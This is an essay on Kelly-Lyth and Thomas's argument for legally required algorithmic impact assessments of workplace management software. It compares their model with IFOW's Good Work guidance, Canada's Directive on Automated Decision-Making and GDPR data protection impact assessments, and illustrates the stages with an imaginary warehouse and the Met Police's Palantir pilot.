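# Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and Anna Thomas on algorithmic impact assessments at work

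## What the article argues and the problem it answers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to take or inform decisions a manager would otherwise make, such as whom to hire, who works which shift, what to pay and whom to dismiss. The Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) notes in *Regulating AI at Work* that gig economy platforms pioneered it and that employers in retail, warehousing and healthcare have since adopted it. In *Algorithmic management*, Kelly-Lyth and Thomas (2023) argue that the law should require a study of such software's possible effects on people before an employer uses it.

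Kelly-Lyth and Thomas propose using algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), which are structured studies of the effects a system may have on people. An organisation starts the assessment before using the system, acts on the findings and keeps the assessment up to date. The law already requires a similar but narrower assessment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and its British version, the UK GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

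### Management by software

Three cases in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work* (Atkinson and Collins, 2024) show how far software can now do a manager's job. HireVue, which sells recruitment software, builds a benchmark from a job description or from data about a client's current employees. Candidates submit CVs, play psychometric games and record video answers, which the software uses to score and rank them. It automatically rejects anyone who falls below the client's benchmark.

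In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices direct workers to the next item and track their movements minute by minute. Workers get a warning if they have too much "time off task", which includes meals and trips to the toilet. The system also ranks workers by picking speed, and managers discipline or dismiss those who are too slow. At Uber, the software offers help to drivers whose average customer rating falls below 4.4 out of 5, and they lose their accounts if the rating does not recover. When the software flags suspected fraud, a human team investigates before closing an account, but Atkinson and Collins regard that step as little more than symbolic.

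A person is still involved in some of these decisions but may have little to contribute. Adams-Prassl gives an extreme example in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, a 2023 post for the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research institute in London. Workers at a large online retailer said the company had sacked them for trying to form a union. The company said in its defence that its local managers neither understood nor controlled the system that did the firing.

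English law gives workers little say when an employer chooses such a system. Employers have a broad prerogative to organise work, and employees must obey reasonable and lawful instructions. Equality law, data protection law and the law of unfair dismissal set limits, but a worker who wants to rely on them often has to discover that an algorithm played a part and then find evidence of how it worked. In an earlier book chapter, *Artificial intelligence and human rights at work*, Atkinson and Collins (2023) add that by the time a court rules or a legislature acts, the problem workers face has probably changed. They therefore want duties that apply in advance, and single out impact assessment and collective bargaining. Kelly-Lyth and Thomas take up impact assessment and ask what a legal duty to carry it out would have to look like.

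### The authors and the special issue

Kelly-Lyth was then a researcher at Oxford on iMANAGE, a project led by Adams-Prassl on how employment law should respond to algorithmic management. Her Oxford staff page also lists her as a research fellow of IFOW, which Thomas directed when the article appeared. Kelly-Lyth has since become a barrister at Blackstone Chambers in London. In 2021, Thomas and Abigail Gilbert co-wrote *The Amazonian Era*, an IFOW report on how algorithmic systems erode the quality of work.

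The article belongs to a special issue of the *European Labour Law Journal* on regulating algorithmic management. Kelly-Lyth was one of the issue's five editors, all from the iMANAGE team (Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues, 2023, *Guest Editorial*). Other contributors wrote about data protection, health and safety, and the role of unions. Kelly-Lyth also wrote a separate article on discrimination, which argued that European equality law already copes remarkably well with biased algorithms and that policymakers should reinforce it instead of rewriting it. This is relevant to the article on AIAs because it shows that she saw value in existing law and did not think assessments had to address the harms of algorithmic management alone.

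### Assessment alongside general rules

Kelly-Lyth and Thomas present AIAs as a complement to "top-down" rules, meaning legal duties and bans that apply to every employer. They call these general obligations crucial, but argue that assessing individual systems adds something general obligations cannot supply, and that it should also inform the general framework. Presumably they mean that lawmakers can use what employers find in many separate assessments to see where a new rule is needed.

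*Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl et al., 2023), which Kelly-Lyth co-wrote for the special issue, develops the top-down part in detail. The article, whose subtitle calls it a blueprint, identifies two gaps in existing law. One is that algorithmic management worsens privacy harms and increases employers' information advantage over workers. The other is a loss of human agency, as at the online retailer whose managers could not explain their own dismissal decisions.

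For the gap in privacy and information, the Blueprint offers outright prohibitions, limits on the purposes for which employers may use data, and rights to information for workers and their representatives. For the loss of agency it proposes human involvement at four points, which it names by their position relative to an automated "loop":

- in the loop, through a ban on fully automated dismissal;
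- after the loop, through a right to meaningful review of a decision;
- before the loop, through information and consultation when an employer is planning a system;
- above the loop, through impact assessments.

Adams-Prassl has since turned these ideas into eight policy options, which show how specific a top-down rule can be. Employers could not monitor workers in bathrooms, in private conversations or off duty, or process data to predict whether someone will exercise a legal right, such as the right to organise. They also could not rely on a worker's consent as the legal basis for algorithmic management, because an employee is rarely free to refuse. The last option is a yearly impact assessment.

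This list makes it fairly clear which questions belong to the general rules and which to the AIA. A general rule can ban cameras in staff toilets, since that decision requires no study of local conditions. Whether a given picking speed is safe is a question for the AIA, because the answer depends on the building, the goods and the people doing the picking, and a statute cannot settle it in advance. A legislature that enacted the AIA without any of the general rules would therefore be adopting only part of what Kelly-Lyth and Thomas propose.

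### Finding risks in a particular workplace

Kelly-Lyth and Thomas give three reasons to think assessment adds value. One is that assessment identifies and evaluates risks and makes it easier to respond to them in a way that suits the setting.

In an example from Thomas's earlier work with Gilbert, which Atkinson and Collins retell, an app used in engineering workplaces times how long each worker takes over a task and finds the fastest. It sets everyone a target of 95 percent of that person's optimum rate. A general duty to protect workers' health applies, but it does not settle whether 95 percent is too high. Someone has to look at the range of physical abilities in that workforce, injuries, and whether the software makes allowance for disabled staff. The answer might be a lower figure, a different way of calculating it, or no target at all.

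Employers might not assess their systems thoroughly. British employers must already assess the health and safety risks of significant changes in working practices and consult their workforce about new technology. Atkinson and Collins report that employers often treat these duties as little more than box-ticking, and attribute this to an underfunded inspectorate and the lack of civil liability for breaches. The duties also cover only health and apply only when a system is introduced. An AIA with a wider scope and regular updates would fix the last two problems, but it would not by itself provide inspectors.

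Some labour lawyers have a more basic worry about the idea of risk itself. Labour law has mostly worked by forbidding harm, whereas a risk assessment invites the employer to ask how much harm is tolerable. In *Reconciling risk and workers' rights*, a forthcoming paper on EU law, Gaudio responds by arguing that where an assessment concerns workers' rights, the law should be read as requiring the employer to eliminate the risk, not just mitigate it. Kelly-Lyth and Thomas do speak of mitigation, so the worry applies to their proposal. They could reply that under their scheme the general rules hold whatever an assessment concludes. That is a good answer where a general rule exists, but without one the employer is left weighing the harm against the benefit, and Gaudio's stricter reading would make a real difference.

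### Between uniform rules and self-regulation

Kelly-Lyth and Thomas also argue that an assessment duty strikes a balance between generalised requirements and complete self-regulation. The law requires employers to examine the system and respond to what they find, but leaves the choice of response partly to them because they know the workplace.

An employer that assesses its own software might seem to be regulating itself with extra paperwork. Andrew Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, examines this problem for AIAs in general. Only the people behind a project have the expertise and information an assessment needs, so firms will inevitably have discretion in how they carry it out, and they will use that discretion under pressure to make profits and avoid liability. A firm that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look for the worst problems, or not to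 record them if it finds them.

Selbst still sees value in AIAs. One goal of an assessment is to get firms to consider and reduce harms early, and the other is to create a record of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from. He expects firms' incentives to make the first goal hard to achieve in full, at least in the short term. He thinks the record is worth having even if compliance is patchy, and that keeping it may over time help make the industry's culture more accountable. His view fits the idea that assessments should inform the general rules, but it gives less support to the hope that they will protect the particular workers subject to a system now.

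Kelly-Lyth was almost certainly aware of the problem, since Atkinson and Collins cite her 2021 commentary on the draft EU AI Act among the works that raise concerns about letting software providers assess themselves. In the article, she and Thomas respond by setting out criteria for an effective obligation, including the stages at which assessment takes place, who takes part and what procedure they follow. An employer bound by such criteria has less freedom than one that writes its own ethics policy.

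There is some evidence that courts can enforce a legal duty of this kind even when organisations assess themselves. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police's DPIA for its use of facial recognition had failed properly to assess the risks to people's rights, even though it discussed privacy. But that case depended on someone being able to bring it. Workers will seldom be able to challenge a DPIA they never see, and the GDPR does not require employers to publish them.

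Defenders and critics of assessment disagree less on this point than they first appear to. Adams-Prassl's policy options include a yearly assessment that would be public except for confidential technical and commercial detail. Worker representatives and regulators would get the full version. Atkinson and Alistair Sackley go further in *Regulating for the Future of Work*, a University of Southampton policy brief. They would bar a company from deploying a system if it could not or would not give workers a detailed AIA, and they would have a specialist regulator license and audit such systems. Selbst's objection seems to me largely right unless self-assessment is one stage in a process that other people can check, as it would be under these proposals.

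### From design to deployment

Finally, Kelly-Lyth and Thomas argue that an assessment duty makes people consider a system's likely impacts at every stage, from design and development to deployment in the workplace.

Some faults are much easier to deal with early. Amazon abandoned a recruitment algorithm that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in a women's college or sports team. An employer that buys a finished product with a fault like that may never find it. Early attention can also improve a system for everyone concerned. BT, the British telecommunications company, built software to allocate jobs to its mobile repair staff and consulted those staff, among others, on the design. According to Adams-Prassl, BT got the savings it hoped for, and the workers kept some say over their schedules. BT did this voluntarily, so the case shows that early involvement can succeed, but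 not whether a legal duty would have the same result.

Many employers do not design the software they use. Atkinson and Collins point out that workers and unions have no relationship with a supplier such as HireVue and no easy way to influence its designs. If the duty fell on the employer alone, it would affect the design only as far as the employer could bargain with the supplier, and a small firm has little bargaining power. Atkinson and Collins would make developers and vendors jointly liable when their products infringe workers' rights. Kelly-Lyth and Thomas treat the choice of who is responsible as one of the criteria for an effective duty, so their scheme could also place obligations on suppliers.

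*Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers* (Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue, 2023), another article in the special issue, criticises existing and proposed EU rules for concentrating too much on design. Psychosocial risks such as stress often arise from how an employer uses a system, and a safe design does not remove them. An employer can use the same scheduling tool to give staff two weeks' notice of a shift or two hours'. This supports Kelly-Lyth and Thomas's insistence on continuing to assess a system once it is in use at work, and it suggests that an assessment that ended at launch would miss much of the harm.

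### Bargaining, rights and the employer's power

Even a well-designed AIA might be second best. Atkinson and Collins argue that laws giving workers an effective voice protect them best. A collective agreement can fit a particular workplace and change as quickly as the technology does, and Kelly-Lyth and Thomas claim much the same advantages for assessment. Unlike an assessment, a union also has members who may refuse to work.

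There is evidence from abroad that this can succeed. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. It found that worker representatives in both used collective institutions to protect workers' privacy and discretion against remote monitoring and workforce management software. In Germany such institutions include works councils, which staff elect to represent them inside a firm. But research reviewed in *Algorithmic Management* suggests that these councils can become powerless over algorithms where union membership is low and collective bargaining is limited.

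That describes most of Britain, where Atkinson and Collins put union membership at 23 percent and the share of workers with at least some terms set by collective agreement at 26 percent. A union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can compel bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, not over recruitment or discipline. Atkinson and Collins therefore accept that bargaining alone is inadequate in the UK. They want a technology representative in every workplace, new individual rights such as a right to contest any algorithmic decision, and bans on technologies that no employer could justify.

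None of this is really an argument against AIAs. In their 2023 chapter, Atkinson and Collins say that collective bargaining and advance duties such as impact assessment reinforce each other, because a union with access to an assessment knows what to bargain about. Kelly-Lyth and Thomas could say the same, and add that a statutory duty also covers the large majority of workplaces, where no union negotiates. They already accept the need for firm rights, since general obligations are half of their scheme. The harder question for them is who would speak for workers during an assessment in a workplace without a union. Consulting workers individually is likely to be a weak check, because each of them depends on the employer for a living.

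In *Collective regulation of algorithmic management*, also in the special issue, Adams and Wenckebach (2023) argue for co-determination rather than consultation alone. Under co-determination, worker representatives share in the decision, and the employer needs their agreement to go ahead. An employer that only has to consult them can proceed over their objections.

Zoe Adams takes the criticism further in her own later work, *Algorithmic Management* (2024), where she argues from a Marxist standpoint that the employer's power rests on property. In her view, the law assumes that whoever owns the business may control the work and the technology, and it treats workers' rights as exceptions that need special justification. Reforms based on transparency and consultation regulate how employers use that power but do not change its source. They may even strengthen it, because a decision looks more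 legitimate after a proper procedure. Adams is criticising transparency and consultation, but her argument easily extends to AIAs, since they are also procedures. An employer could assess a system, consult about it, record the objections and introduce it anyway.

Kelly-Lyth and Thomas's thesis partly answers Adams. She complains that the current legal outlook favours process over red lines, and they want general rules alongside the process. A ban on automated dismissal takes some power away from the employer, even if only a little. They could also say that Adams judges reforms by a different test, which is whether they help workers to organise against capitalism. She supports some limited legal changes on that basis, while Kelly-Lyth and Thomas are trying to improve decisions within the existing employment relationship. A reader who does not share her politics can still accept her description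 of who holds the power. Unless the law forbids a system outright or gives someone else a veto, the employer who commissions the assessment also decides what to do about it.

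## How the proposed assessment works

Kelly-Lyth and Thomas set out the stages, participants and procedure of an assessment, and propose the Good Work Charter as the standard to assess the system against. They describe the charter as a synthesis of legal rights and obligations with ethical principles that apply at work.

IFOW wrote the Charter and has since published several documents on how to run an assessment. IFOW (2021) described four stages in a policy briefing, *Building a Systematic Framework of Accountability for Algorithmic Decision Making*: identify who may be affected, analyse the risks before use, act on the findings, and keep evaluating. Thomas co-wrote IFOW's guidance for employers, published in March 2023, and its guide for union representatives, published in June 2024. Kelly-Lyth is not a named author of any of these three documents, so their details may differ from what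 the article proposes.

### The Good Work Charter

IFOW's *The Good Work Charter* (2018) consists of ten principles:

1. Access: everyone should be able to get good work.
2. Fair pay: everyone should receive a fair wage.
3. Fair conditions: both working conditions and the terms of the job should be fair.
4. Equality: everyone should have equal treatment, free of discrimination.
5. Dignity: a job should respect the dignity of the person doing it.
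6. Autonomy: people should have room to make their own decisions.
7. Wellbeing: work should be good for physical and mental health.
8. Support: everyone should have people and institutions to represent their interests.
9. Participation: everyone should have a part in deciding and improving working conditions.
10. Learning: everyone should have access to careers advice and to education throughout life.

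IFOW's *The Good Work Charter Toolkit* lists the laws, official codes and AI guidance that support each principle. For fair pay, these include the National Minimum Wage Act 1998. Autonomy, which IFOW defines to include making informed choices and having a private life, draws on human rights law, data protection law and the rules on flexible working. An assessor can start from something workers care about and find the relevant laws, instead of going through each statute separately.

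The Charter also picks up harms that a bias test misses. Such a test compares how a system treats different groups, so a system that treats everyone equally badly can pass. IFOW's *Understanding AI at work* illustrates how this might happen with an imaginary clothing company, Brill, which uses an algorithm to predict who will perform well. Brill finds that the algorithm recommends men for pay rises more often than women. Removing gender from the data does not solve the problem, because the system has also learned from sales records in which men sold more. The developer then gives sales less weight, which reduces the bias but makes the predictions less accurate.

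IFOW uses Brill mainly to explain bias. But Brill has also put the system in an app on workers' phones that tracks their movements at all times, and correcting the pay recommendations does not change the tracking. Someone working through the Charter would consider the tracking under autonomy and dignity, even if the app tracked men and women in the same way.

There is some evidence that harms beyond bias are common. In *The New Frontier*, the APPG on the Future of Work, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians, linked constant monitoring and target-setting to marked harm to workers' mental and physical health. The group also found harm under every principle of the Charter. Because IFOW supported the inquiry, the inquiry is not an independent test of the Charter, but the health finding does not depend on IFOW's categories.

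Putting law and ethics in one list can obscure the difference between them. An employer that pays less than the minimum wage breaks the law, while one whose software leaves workers no say over the order of their tasks may not. An assessor who treats all ten principles alike might decide that better training makes up for a breach of equality law. The *Toolkit* makes this less likely by showing which laws lie behind each principle. But the Charter does not rank its principles, so it is more useful for finding problems than for deciding what to do when two principles conflict. Those decisions then depend a lot on who takes part in the assessment.

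### Identifying who may be affected

An imaginary warehouse can illustrate the four stages. A retailer employs 400 people there, a quarter of them through an agency. It wants to buy software that would set each worker's hourly target for picking items off the shelves and allot shifts, giving the fastest pickers first choice.

Abigail Gilbert, Thomas, Gwendolin Barnard and Stephanie Shier wrote IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2023), or GWAIA, with a grant from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance is voluntary and turns the 2021 outline into a series of reports for the employer to produce. According to an IFOW case study, it covers systems that make or inform decisions about access to work or its terms, including pay, promotion, work allocation, performance and discipline. The retailer's software would qualify because it makes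 such decisions, however simple its code.

The employer starts the GWAIA process by bringing together the relevant people, recording the main design choices and proposing how to introduce the system (IFOW, 2023). These people include what IFOW calls accountable agents, who answer for the firm's compliance with the law. They also question the vendor before buying. The retailer might ask what data the targets come from, whether they allow for heavy items and long walks, and whether a local manager can change them. An employer that builds its own system records the same choices itself.

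Vendors may not answer an employer's questions, and IFOW accepts that employers depend on what software companies are willing to disclose. It hopes that responsible buyers will change the market by asking for information. Brittany Smith of the research institute Data & Society described a more direct approach at a 2022 panel, recorded in IFOW's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before the US Congress, made both the company that takes an important decision and the company that builds the technology responsible for assessment. An employer is in a much better position if the vendor has its own duty to produce the information.

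The accountable agents next use what they have learned to judge whether a full assessment would be proportionate. This spares a small firm from running a long exercise over a minor tool. However, IFOW places this check before the organised consultation of workers. Managers who expected objections could decide that the system was low-risk and stop there, and the workers might never hear of it. A legal duty could prevent this by giving workers a say in the check, or by requiring a full assessment for certain decisions.

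If the assessment goes ahead, the employer writes a stakeholder engagement report, in which it identifies who may be affected and explains how it will choose a sample of them to consult. At the warehouse, these people include agency staff as well as employees, supervisors who will have to enforce the targets, and packers whose pace depends on the pickers. The choice of sample matters because if the retailer asked for volunteers on the day shift, it would hear little from night workers, or from parents who cannot take the late shifts the software may give them.

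### Analysing the risks before use

The employer and the workers it consults then examine the system together. IFOW lists activities for this stage, including a discussion of what people value, a review of the main design choices, and "user journey stories", which presumably follow one person's experience of the system from start to finish. The results go into a risk assessment report.

At the 2022 panel, Benoit Deshaies, the official then in charge of the Canadian government's assessment scheme, proposed turning the Charter's principles into questions, such as whether an algorithm affects access to work or changes the fairness of working conditions. For the warehouse, the question about autonomy might be whether pickers can still decide when to slow down.

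Technical audits also inform the analysis. An auditor may test how accurate a system is, how well it handles changes in its data, whether people can understand it, and whether it treats groups fairly. Under the GWAIA, the audit must include enough description and analysis for workers to scrutinise it, so statistics alone would not be enough. IFOW concedes that the guidance does not specify how to choose a good auditor. This is a significant gap for an employer with no technical staff, who may rely on an auditor the vendor recommends.

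Suppose the retailer runs a month's trial in which the software calculates targets but nobody has to meet them. Ten percent of men and ten percent of women would have missed theirs, so an audit for sex bias finds nothing wrong. The team then looks at the case of a picker recovering from a back injury. She misses her target in the aisle with the heaviest goods and drops down the ranking. That leaves her with the late shifts nobody else wants, so she sleeps badly and gets even slower. A reviewer who looked at the targets and the shift rule separately might have approved both, because the harm comes from the link between them.

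This story raises questions under wellbeing, fair conditions and autonomy. It also raises one under equality, because her injury might count as a disability and the audit compared only men and women. The retailer could have found that problem with a better bias test. But the shifts of pickers with no disability would also depend on their speed, and comparing groups would not show whether that was acceptable for any of them.

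### Acting on the findings

The employer then writes an impact mitigation plan. IFOW asks employers to consider design changes, entitlements and rewards. Including rewards makes the exercise broader than an ordinary risk assessment, because the employer has to think about how workers might share in the gains as well as how to protect them.

The most useful design change at the warehouse would probably be to stop using picking speed to assign shifts. The retailer could also lower the targets in aisles with heavy goods. Pickers might be entitled to take a disputed target to a manager with the authority to change it. The retailer might also pay a bonus as a reward if the warehouse becomes more productive.

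Some improvements create new problems. To adjust targets for injured workers automatically, the software needs data about their health, which few people would want a vendor to hold. The retailer could instead let its occupational health staff approve a lower target and enter only the number. That protects privacy better, but it is slower and depends on workers asking for help. A technical audit can't determine which arrangement is better, so the people affected should help choose.

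The 2023 guidance was for employers and engineers, so they decided whether to start an assessment and what went into the plan. Gilbert, Thomas and Brewin (2024) wrote *GWAIA* for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, to prepare union representatives to start and carry out assessments themselves. A longer companion guide, which Watson lists as *A partnership approach* in *Good work in an age of AI*, covers the legal basis and the use of assessments in collective bargaining.

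A union at the warehouse could use the risk report to negotiate a promise that picking speed will never determine shifts. The retailer would find it harder to quietly abandon that promise if it were in a collective agreement than if it were only in the retailer's own mitigation plan. The guide is much less useful in the many workplaces with no recognised union.

### Evaluating the system in use

No assessment before launch will find everything. Smith pointed out that the harms of algorithmic systems affect some people more than others, appear only once the system is in use, and can often be seen only in aggregate. A warehouse picker, for example, knows her own target and shifts but can't see whether injuries have risen in one aisle or whether agency workers now do most of the Sunday night shifts.

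IFOW therefore encourages firms to set up and fund a workplace forum in which accountable agents and workforce representatives monitor the system. Workers can also use the forum to challenge the system and seek redress. At the warehouse, the forum would need regular figures on targets, injuries and shifts, broken down by type of contract. Without them, members would have only individual complaints as evidence, and the retailer could dismiss each as an isolated case.

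The employer also needs to know when to assess the system again. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian government departments to review and update their assessments on a schedule, and also whenever a system's functions or scope change. Both could easily change at the warehouse. The functions would change if the vendor added a feature that predicts who is likely to resign, and the scope would change if the retailer started using picking speeds to choose whom to make redundant, even with the same software.

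Vendors often update software remotely, so the retailer's contract should require advance notice of any significant change. But the warehouse might also start to stock heavier goods, which would make the old targets dangerous even if the software stayed the same. Scheduled reviews and a forum that meets regularly are meant to catch such problems.

Under the GWAIA, the employer also documents how it involved the workforce, what risks it found, how it reduced them and how it will monitor the system. Workers would see much of this through the audit and the forum. Canadian departments must go further and publish their final results. Deshaies thought publication improved the assessments as well as making departments accountable. This is plausible, since officials are likely to take more care over a document that journalists may read.

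### Canada's experience

Canada's Directive, which took effect in April 2019, offers some evidence of what happens when assessment is compulsory. Federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions must complete and publish an assessment before the software goes into production. The Directive does not apply to private employers.

The assessment is an online questionnaire. When Deshaies described it, it had about 80 questions on matters such as how long an impact lasts, how easily the department can reverse it, and whether it falls on vulnerable people. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the answers produce a percentage score and an impact level from I to IV. A score of 25 percent or less means little or no impact, and one above 75 percent means very high impact. The level determines which safeguards the department must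 adopt. Adopting them does not lower the level, which only a new assessment can change.

A fixed questionnaire gives officials less discretion than the GWAIA's proportionality check to decide that their own system needs no scrutiny. But it is also less likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The injured picker's story came from following one person through a particular warehouse, and a standard form might easily have missed it.

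Deshaies told the 2022 panel that the scheme had made departments more aware of harm and had led to decisions that were more accurate and easier to understand. He was describing his own scheme and gave no figures. His practical advice is more persuasive, because some of it concerns what goes wrong. He wanted departments to start assessments at the design stage rather than treat them as a checklist at the end. He also thought assessments had to be mandatory, because otherwise pressure to save time and money would get in the way.

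IFOW counted only three published assessments in its 2021 briefing. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, reported that there were 22 by August 2024, which is still only about four a year since the Directive took effect. No total appears to have been published for 2025 or 2026, although departments have continued to add assessments. The count does not show whether departments assessed every system they should have, or changed any system as a result.

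The Canadian record on algorithmic management is even more limited. According to the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Directive at that time targeted services to outside clients, such as passports and employment insurance. Deshaies said in 2022 that people had raised many concerns about departments using algorithms to evaluate job candidates. His team's first recommendation was to extend the rules to decisions about government employees, and he suggested the Good Work Charter as a possible source of new questions.

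Some assessments of workplace systems have since appeared. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has one from February 2024 for a staffing pilot with Knockri, a tool for evaluating job candidates. Another, from March 2026, in the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), covers an assistant that helps staff handle public servants' pay cases. Neither system directs people's work as software that sets a warehouse worker's pace does. Canada's experience therefore shows that a government can make its own departments assess their systems and publish the results, but it shows little about how assessment affects people managed by software.

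### Trials of the GWAIA

The GWAIA has even less of a track record. IFOW's *Good work recognised as a means for advancing responsible AI* calls it a "Version 1 model" and quotes praise from two experts at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They were commenting on its launch, so their praise concerns the design and not any results. The OECD's international catalogue of AI tools has an entry, *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, that invites firms to get in touch about pilots.

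IFOW plans to test the guidance in a "sandbox", where firms try it on real systems with expert help. Its *Further information and FAQ* lists the uses of AI that IFOW most wants to study, including language models in hiring and the monitoring of workers' physical and emotional states. Each firm would assess at least one system and name a senior manager to lead the work and attend six workshops over 12 months.

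IFOW is still looking for the first group of firms to join its *Responsible AI Sandbox*, according to the sandbox's page. Nobody appears to have published the results of a pilot or an evaluation of the GWAIA, so there is no evidence yet on what an assessment costs, how long it takes or whether it leads employers to change their systems. The sandbox could answer some of these questions, but the firms that volunteer will probably be those that already take the subject seriously, and a legal duty would mostly matter for the others.

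## How it differs from the impact assessments the law already requires

An employer that buys software to manage people often already has to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because the software processes personal data. Kelly-Lyth and Thomas compare their model with the DPIA, which they find inadequate, and propose a way to legislate that would spare employers from doing the same work twice.

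### What Article 35 requires

The duty to carry out an impact assessment comes from Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. At work that is usually the employer, even if a vendor wrote the software.

The employer has to judge whether the processing is likely to put people's "rights and freedoms" at high risk. Article 35 names three cases that always count:

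- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area.

National regulators publish lists of further cases. For anything not listed, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) give nine criteria. The Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection regulators, advised that processing usually needs a DPIA if it meets two of them. One criterion is that the data concerns vulnerable people, and the Working Party counted employees as vulnerable because the imbalance of power makes it hard for them to object. Two others are scoring people and monitoring them systematically. The imaginary warehouse's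 software, which tracks pickers and ranks them by speed, would meet all three.

In the DPIA, the employer must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures to deal with them. At the warehouse, the retailer would have to explain why it needs each picker's speed when a team total might be enough. It must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and "where appropriate" seek the views of the workers or their representatives. If the risk later changes, it must check whether the processing still matches the DPIA.

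If the DPIA shows a high risk that the employer cannot reduce, the employer must consult the regulator before starting. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. In the EU, an employer that skips a required DPIA or does it badly risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

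### Where the DPIA falls short

The weaknesses described here come from the wording of the law and from regulators and campaigners, so the article's own list may differ.

The DPIA focuses on data. Article 35 requires an assessment of the impact on "the protection of personal data", which an employer can easily read as being about security and lawful collection. The warehouse could encrypt its speed records and delete them after a month, and the injured picker would still get the late shifts. Thomas said in evidence to a parliamentary committee, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, that the data protection elements remained essential, but that an assessment should also look at things like whether workers have an equal chance of promotion.

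Recent evidence from Britain suggests that many employers read the duty narrowly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined how employers use automated decisions in recruitment. Most of the DPIAs discussed in the *DPIAs* part of its 2026 findings focused on the tool an employer had bought. They contained little about which hiring decisions the employer would use the tool for, or whether its output would make those decisions or only support them.

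The "high risk" threshold is also uncertain. Under the Working Party's guidelines, meeting one criterion is sometimes enough to require a DPIA, but an employer whose system meets several may still conclude that the risk is not high if it records its reasons. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers everything from hospitals to online magazines, but it leaves the judgment to an employer with an interest in the answer. The ICO found several employers that had not realised they needed a DPIA for their recruitment software.

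Employers also don't have to publish their DPIAs. The Working Party suggested publishing a summary to build trust, but only the regulator can demand the full document. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *Connected Conversation*, reports a discussion in which campaigners and researchers wondered whether anyone knew of good DPIAs. They thought some probably existed but could not tell, because DPIAs tend to surface only when there is a dispute. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has supported requiring public authorities to publish theirs, but that would not cover private employers.

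Consultation is weak for a similar reason. The employer decides when it is "appropriate" to ask workers for their views, and it can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or security. The guidelines expect it to record why it did not ask, or why it went ahead against the workers' views, but workers who cannot see the DPIA cannot see those reasons. In one of the ICO's case studies, a single member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the whole document.

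### The case for enforcing the existing duty

A defender of Article 35 would say that it covers much more than employers assess in practice. The Article 29 Working Party reads "rights and freedoms" as including fundamental rights other than privacy, such as freedom of speech and the prohibition of discrimination. The ICO includes significant social or economic disadvantage, which seems to cover a worker who loses pay or shifts. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* goes further, treating the DPIA as already a form of AIA, one that can connect an individual's right to an explanation with wider oversight of the system. It also acknowledges that DPIAs have shortcomings.

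On this view, Britain needs a regulator that enforces the existing duty. The ICO found signed-off DPIAs with empty risk sections. One employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and rated the remaining risk "very high", but neither reduced the risk nor consulted the ICO. Both failures broke existing law.

Enforcement also seems to have some effect. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO ordered some employers to change their practices, and 16 companies acted on its recommendations. That is a small number, and the ICO chose to examine these employers closely, but it does show that some of the problem goes away when a regulator checks the paperwork.

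Better enforcement would do less about autonomy or the pace of work. An employer could argue that a tiring but lawful target infringes nobody's rights and freedoms, and a regulator staffed by data protection specialists might not disagree. The ICO also could not require an employer to publish a DPIA, because the law does not require it. Enforcement could therefore fix missing and half-finished assessments, but not the weaknesses in the text of Article 35.

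### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

A recent case offers a test of both views. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, began a pilot with the American data company Palantir. Palantir's Foundry software would combine about 90 data sources, many of them about the Met's own officers and staff, to find signs of misconduct, welfare problems and poor culture. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* describes the pilot's 34-page DPIA, which the magazine received in June 2026.

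The Met completed the DPIA on 3 November 2025, before it began loading data into the live system in December. It described the processing as high-risk. The system would cover more than 50,000 employees and look for trends in their sick leave, among other things. Yet the Met answered "Considered and not required" to the form's question about whether the project team planned to consult the people concerned. The general secretary of the Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents officers, said staff were never told about Palantir's AI.

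The Met's data protection officer disagreed with the project team. In advice dated 31 March 2026, more than three months after the data had entered the system, the officer recommended telling staff about the project and answering their concerns, and pointed out that the Met was using data it had collected for other purposes. The officer also questioned whether Palantir needed so much data and asked what would happen to it after the trial.

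Matt Jukes, the Met's deputy commissioner, defended the pilot in a letter to London's deputy mayor. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, Jukes (2026) wrote that it had uncovered serious corruption and sexual misconduct after several failed attempts to combine the force's data. A force looking for corrupt officers also has a good reason not to reveal exactly what it is searching for. But the Met could have talked to the Federation about the pilot's general purpose, the use of sickness records and the right to challenge a result without warning any particular suspect.

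People who favour enforcing existing law can find support here. The form included questions about consultation, purpose and necessity, and the data protection officer found serious problems using only that law. Earlier advice and a regulator that required answers before the data was entered might have fixed most of them.
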